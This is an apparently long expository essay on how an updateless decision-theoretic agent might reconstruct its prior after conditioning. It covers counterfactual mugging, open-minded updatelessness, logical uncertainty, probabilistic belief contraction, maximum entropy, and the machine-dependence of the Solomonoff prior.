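Conditioning this new prior on what she sees could change her choice. Suppose Alice decides that p should have been 0.05. A normal opponent would have swerved if her policy was never to swerve. If she holds that policy fixed and conditions on seeing the car drive on, she becomes certain that her opponent is crazy, and she swerves to avoid the crash. Without this conditioning, never swerving has an expected utility of −0.5 under the new prior and swerving has −1, so an open-minded updateless agent drives on and crashes.

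So Alice needs a value for p. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, an agent who notices a new possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose Nora realises, before she hears anything about the key, that it might be in the garden shed.

| World: the key is in the | Old prior | Shed at 0.2 | Shed at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coat | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
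| kitchen | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| car | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| office | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| shed | – | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both new priors keep the old ratios of 3 to 2 to 4 to 1, so the rule allows either, and it would allow any other weight for the shed. The rule helps Alice even less, because she had thought of only one kind of opponent. She has no ratios to keep, so p could be anything.

The rule may also be wrong about the old ratios. *Open-minded updatelessness* cites Anna Mahtani, and Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who argue that becoming aware of something can be evidence about possibilities the agent already had in mind. If it occurs to Nora for the first time that she might have walked to work that day, she should probably think the car less likely relative to the coat, even though she had already considered both places.

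An agent might prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for "something I have not thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all. Many object that there is no principled way to decide how much to reserve, and some conclude that standard Bayesianism can't represent an agent that becomes aware of new possibilities. De Canson rejects this argument in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. In her view, an agent that notices a new possibility learns to distinguish cases it had lumped together, much as someone who has only thought of "poems" may later separate verse from prose poems. On that view, crazy opponents would have been part of Alice's catch-all from the start.

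If Alice had reserved 0.05 for the catch-all and stands by that figure, p can be at most 0.05, so she should never swerve. If she had reserved 0.3, she still has to decide how much of it to assign to crazy opponents. In the comments on the post, one of its authors agreed that Alice should keep a catch-all, but added that she would still have to choose between the prior of her less aware self and the one she now thinks she should have had.

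The risk that a normal opponent will exploit Alice's open-mindedness by driving on lowers her expected utility by at most 1 here. *Open-minded updatelessness* also describes a more cautious agent that refuses to revise its policy when doing so would let others exploit it. If p is 1/2, the cautious agent's expected utility in Chicken is −5, compared with −1 for the open-minded agent.

### Removing evidence but keeping logic

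Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* that "this whole reconstructed-prior business seems fishy". He pointed out that a reconstructed prior is supposed to leave out all the agent's empirical evidence but include everything it has worked out by reasoning, and he questioned whether empirical evidence and the results of reasoning are so distinct.

When an agent sets aside its evidence, it can be unclear which knowledge it should remove. Suppose an agent has never worked out a certain digit of pi, but reads on a calculator that it is odd. The agent has learned a mathematical fact from empirical evidence. If it removes everything it learned through its senses, it no longer knows that the digit is odd and might give "even" a probability of one half. If it keeps all its mathematical knowledge, that probability stays at zero. Someone who worked out the digit by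 hand has the same problem on a smaller scale, because they relied on seeing the figures they had written down.

Kokotajlo also thought that the races would start again. One of the post's authors took him to mean that nobody knows how to assign priors to logical statements, and replied that this is a problem for any theory that needs such priors. Kokotajlo then described how agents could influence each other's reconstructed priors. An agent could commit to some strange threat that others had never considered. When they found out, they would add the possibility to their priors, perhaps with a high probability, and might conclude that they should have planned to give in. Because no agent can work out all the consequences of its beliefs at once, each would still gain by committing before the others finished thinking.

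Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the post, replied that this differs from ordinary updating because other agents gain only an incentive to make Alice aware of things she would have wanted to know from the start. If she should have given crazy opponents a high probability, she would have swerved anyway, and a normal opponent would have taken advantage of that. This answers the objection only if Alice gives the new possibility the right weight. An opponent can still manipulate her by making a threat so vivid that she overestimates its prior probability. Kokotajlo granted that ignoring empirical evidence probably makes the races less severe, though he didn't think it would end them.

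Clifton has since explained that open-minded agents were also meant to revise their priors after reflecting philosophically on how to set them. He suggests that an agent that can't work out the ideal prior should go by its best estimate of the expected utilities that prior would give. This resembles Meacham's method of averaging over the priors the agent may have had, except that here the agent is unsure what it should have believed. Clifton concedes that it is very unclear how to form such an estimate.

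### A coin made of mathematics

The distinction between logical and empirical evidence matters most when Omega uses a logical coin, such as the parity of a distant digit of pi. Suppose Omega offers the usual terms, with odd in place of tails and even in place of heads. It tells the agent that the digit is odd, and the agent confirms this by checking the calculation.

The weight of "even" can't come from a known chance, because nothing random happened and a false mathematical statement never has any chance of being true. A strict ur-prior doesn't help either. De Canson describes several versions of orthodox Bayesianism, which all require certainty about whatever is necessarily true but differ on which kind of necessity matters. If the digits of pi count as necessary, an ideal agent would have known them all before it had any evidence, so it would have given "even" probability zero and should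 refuse to pay. To have a reason to pay, an agent has to use a prior that leaves mathematical truths uncertain.

The agent also has trouble saying what would happen if the digit were even. Once it has proved that the digit is odd, assuming that it is even leads to a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. The agent could prove both that Omega would pay it $10,000 and that Omega would pay it nothing. An ordinary coin doesn't raise this problem, because a world in which it lands heads is consistent and the agent can work out what Omega would do there. For the even digit, the agent no longer has either number it needs, the prior probability or the gain from paying. Dai's 2023 list of unsolved problems in decision theory includes how to define such suppositions and whether choices based on them would be sensible.

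Before it calculated the digit, the agent had neither problem. It had no proof that the digit was odd, so it could consider both cases. About half the known digits of pi are even, so one half would have been a reasonable credence. This suggests that an agent could use its credence from an earlier stage of reasoning as the missing prior.

### How early a state to use

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that makes this idea more precise. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. When it can't detect a pattern in a series of statements in the time available, its probabilities for them approach the frequency with which such statements are true. It can therefore learn to give "this digit is even" a probability of about one half before it has time to compute the digit. In a comment on Dai's post,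 Martín Soto reported that he and Demski had been using logical inductors to build updateless algorithms and had run into some of the problems on Dai's list.

An agent may be able to recover an early state of this kind even after overwriting it. If the algorithm uses no random numbers and takes in no observations, an agent that knows its own program can rerun it from the beginning and stop before it reaches the digit. If the algorithm did take in observations, the agent also needs a record of them. Dai points out that updateless decision theory assumes the agent has access to its own source code and inputs, which humans don't have.

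But the agent has to decide at which stage to stop. Early on, a logical inductor's probabilities depend on arbitrary details of its program. They may also be inconsistent, with 0.5 for one statement and 0.3 for another that it has not yet recognised as equivalent. If the stakes are equal, the agent's choice could then depend on how Omega words the offer. If the agent stops too late, the inductor has already found the answer.

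There may be no natural stopping point in between, as Demski's earlier example shows. The logical coin in that example is whether a number near 10¹⁰⁰ is prime. Suppose the number's smallest factor is 11 and the agent tests for small factors in order.

| Factors tested so far | Probability that the number is prime | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/230 | Refuse |
| 2 | 1/115 | Refuse |
| 2, 3 | 1/77 | Pay |
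| 2, 3, 5 | 1/61 | Pay |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 1/53 | Pay |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 0 | Refuse |

The agent should pay only if it stops after testing 3 and before testing 11. Every row gives a reasonable opinion for someone who has done that much work, so the agent can't use reasonableness to choose between them.

The rule that Demski considers in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), described earlier, would let the stopping point advance over time, but it doesn't specify how fast. Suppose Omega first asks for $100 in week 100 of the agent's reasoning, which is also when the agent learns the digit, and asks again every week. An agent that always uses its beliefs from halfway through its history stops paying in week 200, after handing over $10,000. An agent that in week t uses its beliefs from week √t stops in week 10,000, after handing over $990,000. Both agents follow the rule. Demski wants the delay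 to be long enough for an agent that meets many muggings with separate coins to learn to pay, but this doesn't determine a particular speed.

Accuracy can't determine which prior to use either. If the agent chose the most accurate state of its reasoning, it would choose the latest, in which it knows that the digit is odd and has no reason to pay. Demski concludes that selecting a prior for updateless choice requires a standard for probabilities "beyond mere accuracy".

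## Symmetry: equal weights and maximum entropy

Symmetry is one such standard. If an agent once had no reason to think one possibility likelier than another, it arguably should have given them equal probabilities, whatever it learned later. John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference in 1921. Norton notes in *Problems for Probability* that Keynes warned, right after defining the principle, that it can lead to contradictions. An agent that has already conditioned can still apply the principle, because it only needs to remember what it knew before conditioning, not the probabilities it assigned.

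### Exchanging heads and tails

*The Well-Posed Problem*, by the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973), starts from the requirement that anyone who has the same information in two problems should assign the same probabilities in both. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin has two sides, heads and tails, and will land on one of them. It gives heads probability p and tails 1 − p. If we swap the names, the agent knows exactly as much about the renamed coin as about the original, so it should again give heads probability p. But the side now called heads was previously called tails and had probability 1 − p. So p = 1 − p, and p is one half.

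The forum post *What makes a probability question well defined part II* uses the same argument for a die. The faces are interchangeable, so the only consistent answer is one sixth each. Giving a 1 a probability of one half because the die either shows a 1 or it doesn't would be inconsistent, since every other number would then need one half as well.

The argument assumes that nothing the agent knew distinguished heads from tails. In counterfactual mugging the stakes distinguish them, because Omega pays on heads and collects on tails. If the agent thinks the stakes had no influence on the toss, it can ignore them. If it suspects that Omega chose a coin that would probably land tails, swapping the names "heads" and "tails" changes the problem, and the argument no longer gives each side a probability of one half. The argument also requires the agent to leave out the news that the coin landed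 tails.

Norton stresses how much the probabilities for a tossed coin depend on the mechanics of the toss. Because the toss treats both sides alike, there is a positive reason for equal probabilities, whereas the principle of indifference requires only the absence of a reason for unequal ones. Suppose two coins are on display and nobody knows how they got there. Someone who is indifferent between no heads, one head and two heads gives each a probability of 1/3. Someone who treats them as tossed coins gives one head a probability of 1/2 and the other two cases 1/4 each. But if the coins belong to a collector, they very likely show one head and one tail, so that visitors can see both sides.

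The principle might also help with Lizard World. An agent that knew of no difference between lizards who reward refusing and lizards who reward paying would give them equal weights, so rewards of equal size would cancel out. But an agent that has ever seen anybody reward or punish generosity has some evidence about which kind is more likely.

### Giving up a belief

Nora can't give each of her four places a prior probability of a quarter, because the ratio of coat to kitchen is 3 to 2 in her posterior and must have been the same in her prior. She could keep that ratio and use symmetry only for the car and the office.

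Researchers on belief change call an operation of this kind contraction. *Can Information Theory Help Us Remove Outdated Beliefs?* (Olsson, 1995) gives an example. You read that a man named Herman has confessed to a crime, so you come to believe he did it. The next day you learn that he never confessed, and you have to give up the belief without concluding that he is innocent.

Peter Gärdenfors (1986), in *The dynamics of belief*, proposed postulates for doing this with probabilities. The most important one for the present purpose is that if the agent gives up a belief and then conditions on it again, it should get back the probabilities it started with. Olsson describes contraction as "backward" conditioning for this reason. It follows that the contracted state always has the form

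εQ + (1 − ε)Q*,

where Q is the agent's current state and Q* is the state it would adopt if it came to think the abandoned belief false. This is the probabilistic version of the Harper identity. It is the formula P = aQ + (1 − a)R with other letters, so the proportion ε and the second state Q* are the two unknowns that conditioning erased.

Olsson uses an example with five worlds to show how little the postulates determine. The agent believes that one of the first three worlds is actual, and has ruled out the third on other grounds. It then gives up the belief that one of the first three is actual. The table shows three of the results that the postulates allow.

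| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | Proportion kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| First result | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second result | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Third result | 1/16 | 3/16 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Another postulate requires some consistency between contractions. If the agent makes world 5 three times as probable as world 4 when it gives up one belief, it must use the same ratio when it gives up a stronger belief that also excluded both worlds. Any other ratio would be just as acceptable if the agent used it in both cases.

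The philosopher Isaac Levi holds that a state of belief consists of the agent's full beliefs and a "confirmational commitment", which determines what probabilities the agent would assign given any set of full beliefs it might have. An agent with such a commitment could look up both unknowns, but it would in effect have stored its prior.

Olsson proposes a further requirement, that giving up a belief should make the agent more uncertain. He measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a distribution P is

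H(P) = −Σ P(w) log P(w).

Entropy is zero when one world is certain and highest when all worlds are equally probable. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of two worlds and zero to a third. It could move to 1/16, 1/16 and 14/16 without violating the postulates. Its entropy would fall from 1 bit to about 0.67, so it would have become more opinionated by giving up a belief, which Olsson rules out.

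The requirement is reasonable for someone like the reader of the news about Herman, who has lost a reason for a belief and gained none for its opposite. But it is unsuitable for recovering a prior, because an agent may have started out nearly sure of the third world and become less certain after learning that it was false. A rule that forbids the reverse step would exclude the agent's true prior.

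### Choosing the weights by maximum entropy

In 2003, Arthur Ramer turned the demand for uncertainty into a definite rule. The agent should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that would yield Q again after conditioning. He called this indifferent contraction.

The calculation is short. For a mixture of Q and R in proportions a and 1 − a, the entropy is

H(P) = aH(Q) + (1 − a)H(R) − a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

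The second term is largest when R gives all m excluded worlds the same probability, in which case H(R) = ln m. That leaves only a to choose. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives H(Q) − ln m = ln a − ln(1 − a), and therefore

a/(1 − a) = exp(H(Q))/m.

If Q gave k worlds equal probabilities, exp(H(Q)) would be k. In general, exp(H(Q)) is the number of equally probable worlds that would have the same entropy as Q. Nora's posterior of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.673, and exp(0.673) is 1.96. With two excluded worlds, a = 1.96/(1.96 + 2), or about 0.495.

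Ramachandran, Ramer and Nayak define the rule directly in *Probabilistic Belief Contraction* (2012). They set h to 2 to the power H(P), where P is their name for the agent's current state and H uses base-2 logarithms. They multiply every remaining world's probability by h/(h + m) and give each excluded world 1/(h + m). For Nora, H is 0.971 bits and h is again 1.96, so the two versions agree.

Nora could describe the same possibilities more finely. If the office has ten rooms and she counts each as a separate place, there are eleven excluded worlds, and a falls to 1.96/12.96, or about 0.151.

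| The key is in the | Nora's prior | Tom's prior | Maximum entropy, office as one place | Maximum entropy, office as ten rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coat | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.297 | 0.091 |
| kitchen | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| car | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.253 | 0.077 |
| office | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.253 | 0.772 |

If the office counts as one place, the rule happens to give the house nearly the weight Nora gave it, but it does not reproduce her preference for the car over the office. If the office counts as ten rooms, the rule comes close to Tom's whole prior. Nora and Tom have the same posterior but different priors, so if they use the same description, the rule must give them the same answer, and that answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

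The agent's description of the worlds can also determine whether it pays Omega. If the agent considers just two worlds, tails has an entropy of zero and there is one excluded world, so heads gets probability 1/2 and the agent pays. Now suppose that after seeing tails, the agent is still unsure about seven unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow, and considers yes and no equally likely for each. There are then 128 remaining worlds. If the agent still treats heads as a single world, heads gets probability 1/129, which is below the threshold of 1/101. Paying would lose about $22 in expectation, so the agent refuses. If it divides heads by the same seven questions, there are 128 excluded worlds, so heads gets probability 1/2 again and the agent pays.

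### Keeping unrelated beliefs

Ramachandran, Ramer and Nayak prove that indifferent contraction is a version of full meet contraction. After giving up a belief, the agent is certain only of statements true in all the worlds it previously thought possible and in all the worlds where the abandoned belief is false. They think the agent gives up too much this way.

Suppose Nora is also certain that the cleaner came today, and she then gives up her belief that the key is in the house. The key is outside the house in four worlds, because it can be in the car or the office and the cleaner either came or didn't. Indifferent contraction gives each of these worlds a probability of 1/5.96, or about 0.168. Nora's confidence that the cleaner came falls from 1 to 0.66, though she has learned nothing about the cleaner. She remains certain that if the key is in the house, the cleaner came.

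Whether that loss is a mistake depends on which prior she wants. Suppose she wants her prior from just before she learned about the key. If she already knew about the cleaner, that prior should give probability 1 to the cleaner having come, and the rule doesn't. If she wants her prior from before she learned either fact, she should be unsure about the cleaner even if the key is in the house, and the rule gets that wrong too. To avoid both errors, she has to specify exactly which evidence she is undoing, and exclude or readmit worlds accordingly.

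Ramachandran, Ramer and Nayak offer three variants.

| Rule | Excluded worlds that get positive weight | What else the agent must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Submaximal entropy contraction | All, equally | A different way to set the proportion |
| Minimal contraction | One, which gets nearly all the probability | A way to pick that world |
| Preferential contraction | The most plausible ones, equally | An ordering of worlds by plausibility |

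Submaximal entropy contraction is still full meet, so Nora would again become unsure about the cleaner. Minimal contraction avoids this if it picks a world in which the cleaner came, but then Nora is nearly certain that the key is in, say, the car. Preferential contraction does better if Nora considers worlds where the cleaner came more plausible than the others. Only two excluded worlds then return, she stays certain about the cleaner, and a is 0.495.

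But her posterior gives every excluded world probability zero, so it does not contain the ordering. *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (2025) describes a general theorem that links orderings of this kind to contraction rules that meet the standard axioms for belief without probabilities. An agent that has kept such an ordering has something like Spohn's ranks. Preferential contraction could then exclude Lizard World by ranking it below heads, but this would give it a weight of exactly zero, which is a drastic way to represent a small probability.

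### Setting the proportion by argument

In *Probabilistic Belief Contraction Using Argumentation*, Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2015) observe that researchers had largely ignored how to choose the proportion in the Harper identity. They imagine a debate between the agent, who defends its belief, and an opponent, who holds the second state and argues that the belief is false. An argument consists of premises that imply the conclusion, and its strength is the joint probability that its owner gives to the premises. The method excludes arguments whose premises are certain, then compares the strongest remaining argument on each side. If the agent's has strength x and the opponent's has strength y, the agent keeps a proportion of x/(x + y).

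In the worked example, the agent's best argument has strength 0.75 and the opponent's has 0.8, so the agent's share is 0.75/1.55, or about 0.48. If the best arguments are equally strong, the side with more of them gets the larger share.

Nora's best argument that the key is in the house is that it is in the coat, which has strength 0.6. If her opponent has her old opinion about the places outside, the best reply is that it is in the car, with strength 0.8. Nora's share of the total strength is then 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, but the correct figure for her prior is 0.5. Tom's opponent would argue for the office with strength 0.9, which gives 0.40, but Tom's correct figure is 0.1. The strengths depend on how evenly each side spreads its probability over the places, which has little to do with how probable the evidence was beforehand.

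Chhogyal and colleagues also take the second state as given, so their method addresses only one of the two unknowns. They assume that the agent is still unsure about something, which rules out an agent in the mugging that considers only heads and tails.

*Probabilistic Belief Contraction* (Chhogyal, Nayak and Sattar, 2015), a separate paper with a similar title, links the proportion a to entrenchment, the agent's reluctance to give up the belief. It reports that, on a standard measure of divergence between distributions, the old state and the contracted one differ by −log a, which depends only on the proportion. The agent therefore can't find a by looking for the smallest change, since the change keeps shrinking as a approaches 1, where the agent gives up nothing.

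Entrenchment yields a definite proportion, but probably the wrong one for an updateless agent. Someone who has watched a coin land tails in good light will be very reluctant to give up that belief. If they therefore set *a* close to 1, heads gets almost no weight and they refuse to pay Omega, even though how well they saw the coin makes no difference to how likely heads was before the toss.

### The finest description

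One response to the problem of Nora's office is to always use the finest description available. People seem to do this when they correct "no heads, one head, two heads" to four outcomes for two tossed coins. It also gives the right answer in the mugging with seven extra questions, as long as the agent divides heads as finely as tails. But some questions that distinguish possible worlds on Earth may make no sense in Lizard World, and Lizard World may vary in ways that have no counterpart on Earth.

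Norton argues that there is often no finest description. His example is the colour of a book that nobody has seen. Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, and any range can be split into smaller ones without end. Giving equal probabilities to equal ranges of wavelength makes 400–500 nanometres as probable as 600–700. But someone could equally well describe colours by frequency. The same two ranges are then about 150 and 70 terahertz wide, so the same rule makes the first more than twice as probable as the second.

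The difficulty also arises with finitely many cases. Norton describes a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Someone has chosen a square. If each row has a probability of one fifth, the single squares at the top and bottom have one fifth each. Both are in the middle column, so that column must have at least two fifths. But the columns are arranged just like the rows, so by the same reasoning the middle column should have one fifth. Here there is a finest description, the individual squares, and equal weights at that level give each square 1/13. The rows are then not equally probable, and neither are the columns.

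*A New Approach to Probabilistic Belief Change* (Rens and Meyer, 2015) weights each readmitted world according to its distance from the worlds the agent currently thinks possible, rather than by counting worlds. In the paper's example, worlds differ on whether a phone call will come, whether the battery will last and whether a charger is within reach, and the distance between two worlds is the number of these facts on which they differ. Adding a fourth fact could change the distances, so the weights still depend on how the worlds are described. The more elaborate of the paper's two methods also changes the ratios among the remaining worlds' probabilities, in one case from 9:1 to about 1.7:1, so conditioning can't have produced the agent's posterior from the resulting prior.

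### Jaynes's appeal to invariance

Jaynes thought that being indifferent between events leads to trouble, and recommended being indifferent between problems instead, as in the argument about renaming the sides of a coin. The answer should not depend on anything the statement of the problem leaves open. His main example is a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in the 1880s. If someone draws a chord at random across a circle, how likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle?

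| What the solver treats as evenly distributed | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|
| The chord's angle at one end | 1/3 |
| The distance of the chord from the centre | 1/2 |
| The position of the chord's midpoint within the circle | 1/4 |

Jaynes noted that the problem does not specify the circle's size or exact position, so a solution should work equally well for a slightly smaller circle or one slightly to the side. He pictured long straws falling on a floor. If the angles of the chords they formed were evenly distributed for one circle, they would not be for a smaller circle inside it, which eliminates 1/3. If the chords' midpoints were spread evenly over one circle, they would not be spread evenly over a circle shifted to one side, which eliminates 1/4 and leaves only 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the lengths of 128 chords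 closely matched his prediction.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same requirements about direction, size and position can lead to any of Bertrand's three answers, depending on how one imagines the chord being chosen. Jaynes imagined a straw that falls without regard to the circle, so moving the circle changes which chord the straw makes. Drory concludes that Jaynes's straw-throwing experiment did not confirm an independent argument, because the mathematics already described throwing straws. He also reports his own experiment, which supports a different answer.

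Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, accepts that there are several answers because he thinks Bertrand asked several questions at once. Someone who specifies how to choose the chord gets a single answer. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, objects that the principle was supposed to handle ignorance of how the chord is chosen. If it works only once the method is specified, it can't help someone who doesn't know the method, such as Nora. She could have counted rooms if she had known that she was equally likely to leave her key in any room she entered, but she knows of no such process.

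Her case also has much less symmetry for Jaynes's test to use than a coin toss does. She could exchange two identical desks in the office without changing anything she knows, but she can't do the same with the car and the office, because she knows a great deal about how she uses each of them. She therefore learns nothing from invariance about the ratio between their probabilities, or about the ratio of either to the probability of the house. Jaynes himself left one famous puzzle unsolved: if a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, how likely is it to be at least three-quarters wine? He suspected that the problem was so underspecified that no distribution could satisfy every invariance.

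### Whether any rule could avoid the problem

In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller give an example in which someone knows nothing about whether an object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only term in the description, maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/2. If "colourful" means "red, blue or green" and each colour is a separate yes-or-no question, seven of the eight combinations of answers count as colourful, so the probability is 7/8. Halpern and Koller prove that the difficulty is not limited to maximum entropy, because any rule that ignores irrelevant information and gives the same answer under every redescription can do essentially nothing beyond logical deduction. Nora can deduce only that her prior had the form aQ + (1 − a)R, which she already knew.

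Grunwald (2013) is more optimistic in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*. He interprets maximum entropy as a strategy in a game and distinguishes several ways of using the resulting distribution. He says this avoids the dependence on description in many cases. But an updateless agent multiplies the weights by utilities and adds up the results, so it needs the weights to be actual probabilities.

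Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, argue from accuracy instead. They derive conditioning from the aim of having beliefs as close to the truth as possible, but to derive equal probabilities they must add an assumption so strong that, as they acknowledge, it may beg the question.

Norton doubts that complete ignorance corresponds to any set of probabilities. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), he argues that someone who knows nothing should have the same degree of belief in every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible, including combinations of outcomes. For two coins, "exactly one head" would get the same value as "heads on the first coin and tails on the second", though it also includes tails on the first and heads on the second. Probabilities can't behave like this, because the probability of "exactly one head" is the sum of the probabilities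 of those two cases. If Nora was once ignorant in this sense about where she left the key, she never had a ratio of probabilities between the car and the office, and an equal split would give the updateless formula a number that didn't represent her beliefs.

Halpern and Koller propose a compromise in which a rule need only give the same answer under redescriptions that respect the language, because they think a choice of language carries information about the world. Someone who has separate words for colours and birds might accept replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not replacing "red" with "sparrow". They construct rules that are unaffected by a chosen class of redescriptions and can still reach conclusions that deduction can't. Nora would have to decide whether dividing the office into rooms belongs to that class, and her posterior is the same either way.

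## Simplicity: deriving the weights from a general rule

Simplicity is another standard for setting a prior. If simpler worlds deserve more weight, an agent can calculate the weights after conditioning as well as before, because ruling out a world doesn't make it less simple. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) presents this as a solution to the problem of old evidence. Under Hutter's rule, a hypothesis has the same prior whether or not anyone already knows the evidence. A hypothesis tailored to fit the evidence is more complex, so it gets less weight.

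### Program length as a measure of simplicity

Ray Solomonoff published the rule in 1964. It measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the computer programs that produce it. The programs are strings of 0s and 1s that run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million 1s have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because a program has to list them.

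The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, gives a hypothesis H the weight

w(H) = 2^(−K(H)),

so each additional bit halves the weight. Solomonoff's own version counts every program that produces a given output, not just the shortest:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely add bits to a program already counted. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains M(x) as roughly the probability that the machine would output x if someone fed it random bits. The two versions agree up to a constant factor.

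In counterfactual mugging, the agent would compare the shortest program for the heads world with the shortest for the tails world. If the heads program is d bits longer, the odds of heads to tails are 1 to 2^d. Paying is right if those odds are better than 1 to 100, so the agent should pay if the heads program is at most 6 bits longer (odds of 1 to 64) and refuse if it is 7 or more bits longer (odds of 1 to 128 or worse).

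The rule also handles Nora's office better than maximum entropy does. A program that picks out one of the office's ten rooms needs about 3.3 more bits than one that picks out only the office. Each room therefore gets about a tenth of the office's weight, and the ten together get about as much as the undivided office. Hutter proves that simple regroupings of this kind change the universal prior by at most a constant factor.

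### How much the machine matters

The constant factors arise because the length of the shortest program depends on the machine. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For a suitable universal machine U and any other machine T, there is a number b such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + b for every x.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves this by simulating T on U. Any program for T will run on U when preceded by a code that specifies T, and b is the length of that code. The same argument limits how much the complexity of a string can differ between two programming languages, such as Lisp and Python. The theorem does not hold for some universal machines that need overly long inputs, such as one that requires every input to be written as a long row of 1s.

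Suppose machine A needs b₁ bits to imitate machine B, and B needs b₂ bits to imitate A. Switching machines can change the difference in length between two worlds' programs by up to c = b₁ + b₂ bits, and so change their relative weight by a factor of up to 2^c. If c is 7, this is enough to reverse the agent's choice.

| Machine | Shortest tails program | Shortest heads program | Odds of heads to tails | Expected gain from paying |
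|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 bits | 50 bits | 1:1 | $4,950 |
| B | 47 bits | 54 bits | 1:128 | −$22 |

Computers usually store a single letter in eight bits, so a c of 7 is tiny. Hutter considers a constant of 100 reasonable, and perhaps even 2³⁰. If c is 100, the relative weight of two worlds can change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

If the programs differ enough in length, the right choice is the same on every machine within that range. If c is 100, the agent should refuse on all of them when the heads program is at least 107 bits longer than the tails program on machine A, and pay when it is at least 94 bits shorter. A fair coin falls between these limits, but Lizard World may not. If its program is 150 bits longer than that of either Earth world on machine A, it is at least 50 bits longer on the others. Refusing would then be right only if the lizards offered about $10¹⁹. But a program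 can specify a number that large in a few extra bits, so this argument also needs a limit on how good a reward can be.

Defenders of the universal prior reply that the choice of machine matters less as evidence accumulates. Neth explains that agents who start with different machines almost surely converge on the same predictions if they learn from the same data. So an agent that wants its prior from just before the toss can condition the universal prior on everything it knew by then, including how thousands of other coins had landed, and will probably get about one half for heads on any ordinary machine.

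However, the theorems limit only the total error over a long sequence of predictions, so the error at any one toss can still be large. Hutter points out that after n identical observations, the universal prior gives an exception a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is higher when n is a simple number. It therefore gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2²⁰ than on a typical day around then.

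An agent that sets aside all its evidence has no data left to make the machines' probabilities converge. Convergence also applies only to posteriors. Once the coin has landed tails, agents using machines A and B agree about the coin, but the prior odds they would reconstruct still differ by a factor of 128.

### Choosing a machine after the toss

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that choosing a machine biased towards a particular string would require knowing the string beforehand. This gives some protection against a biased choice if the agent picks its machine before it learns anything. But an agent that has already seen tails knows the result, and may prefer a machine that lets it keep its $100.

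Such a machine is easy to construct. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that mixing a universal prior with any computable environment gives another universal prior, even if that environment gets half the weight. A theorem in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) implies that every such mixture is also the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. An agent could therefore choose a machine that gives Lizard World a prior probability of one half and still claim to be using the universal prior.

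Leike and Hutter use this freedom to mislead AIXI, a theoretical agent that conditions a universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected reward. They pick an arbitrary computable policy and put half the prior weight on an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from that policy, then never rewards it again. AIXI follows the policy unless it expects to earn almost nothing by doing so. Demski had defended conditioning by arguing that an agent can lower its probability for a strange god as evidence comes in. AIXI gets no such evidence while it follows the policy, because the strange environment then looks exactly like the normal one.

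For an agent that makes only one choice, between two actions, Leike and Hutter's method can produce a machine on which the choice makes no difference. Every program begins with an extra bit that determines whether the machine swaps the actions. Half the weight goes to programs that swap them, so both actions have the same expected reward.

Several researchers have tried to avoid choosing a machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, averages over all universal machines, but proves that the average is itself the prior of some universal machine, so the choice of machine becomes a choice of weights. Updating the average on data again gives the prior of a universal machine. A universal prior may therefore already contain evidence, since somebody may have built that evidence into the machine.

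Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, starts from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard for other machines to imitate. He studies a process in which machines imitate one another at random, hoping to weight each machine by how often it comes up in the long run. He proves that no stable weights exist for the set of all machines, and his physical interpretation suggests that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too. Another proposal is to allow only machines that a familiar machine can imitate with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the familiar machine. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls identifying natural machines the field's most important open problem, and probably its hardest.

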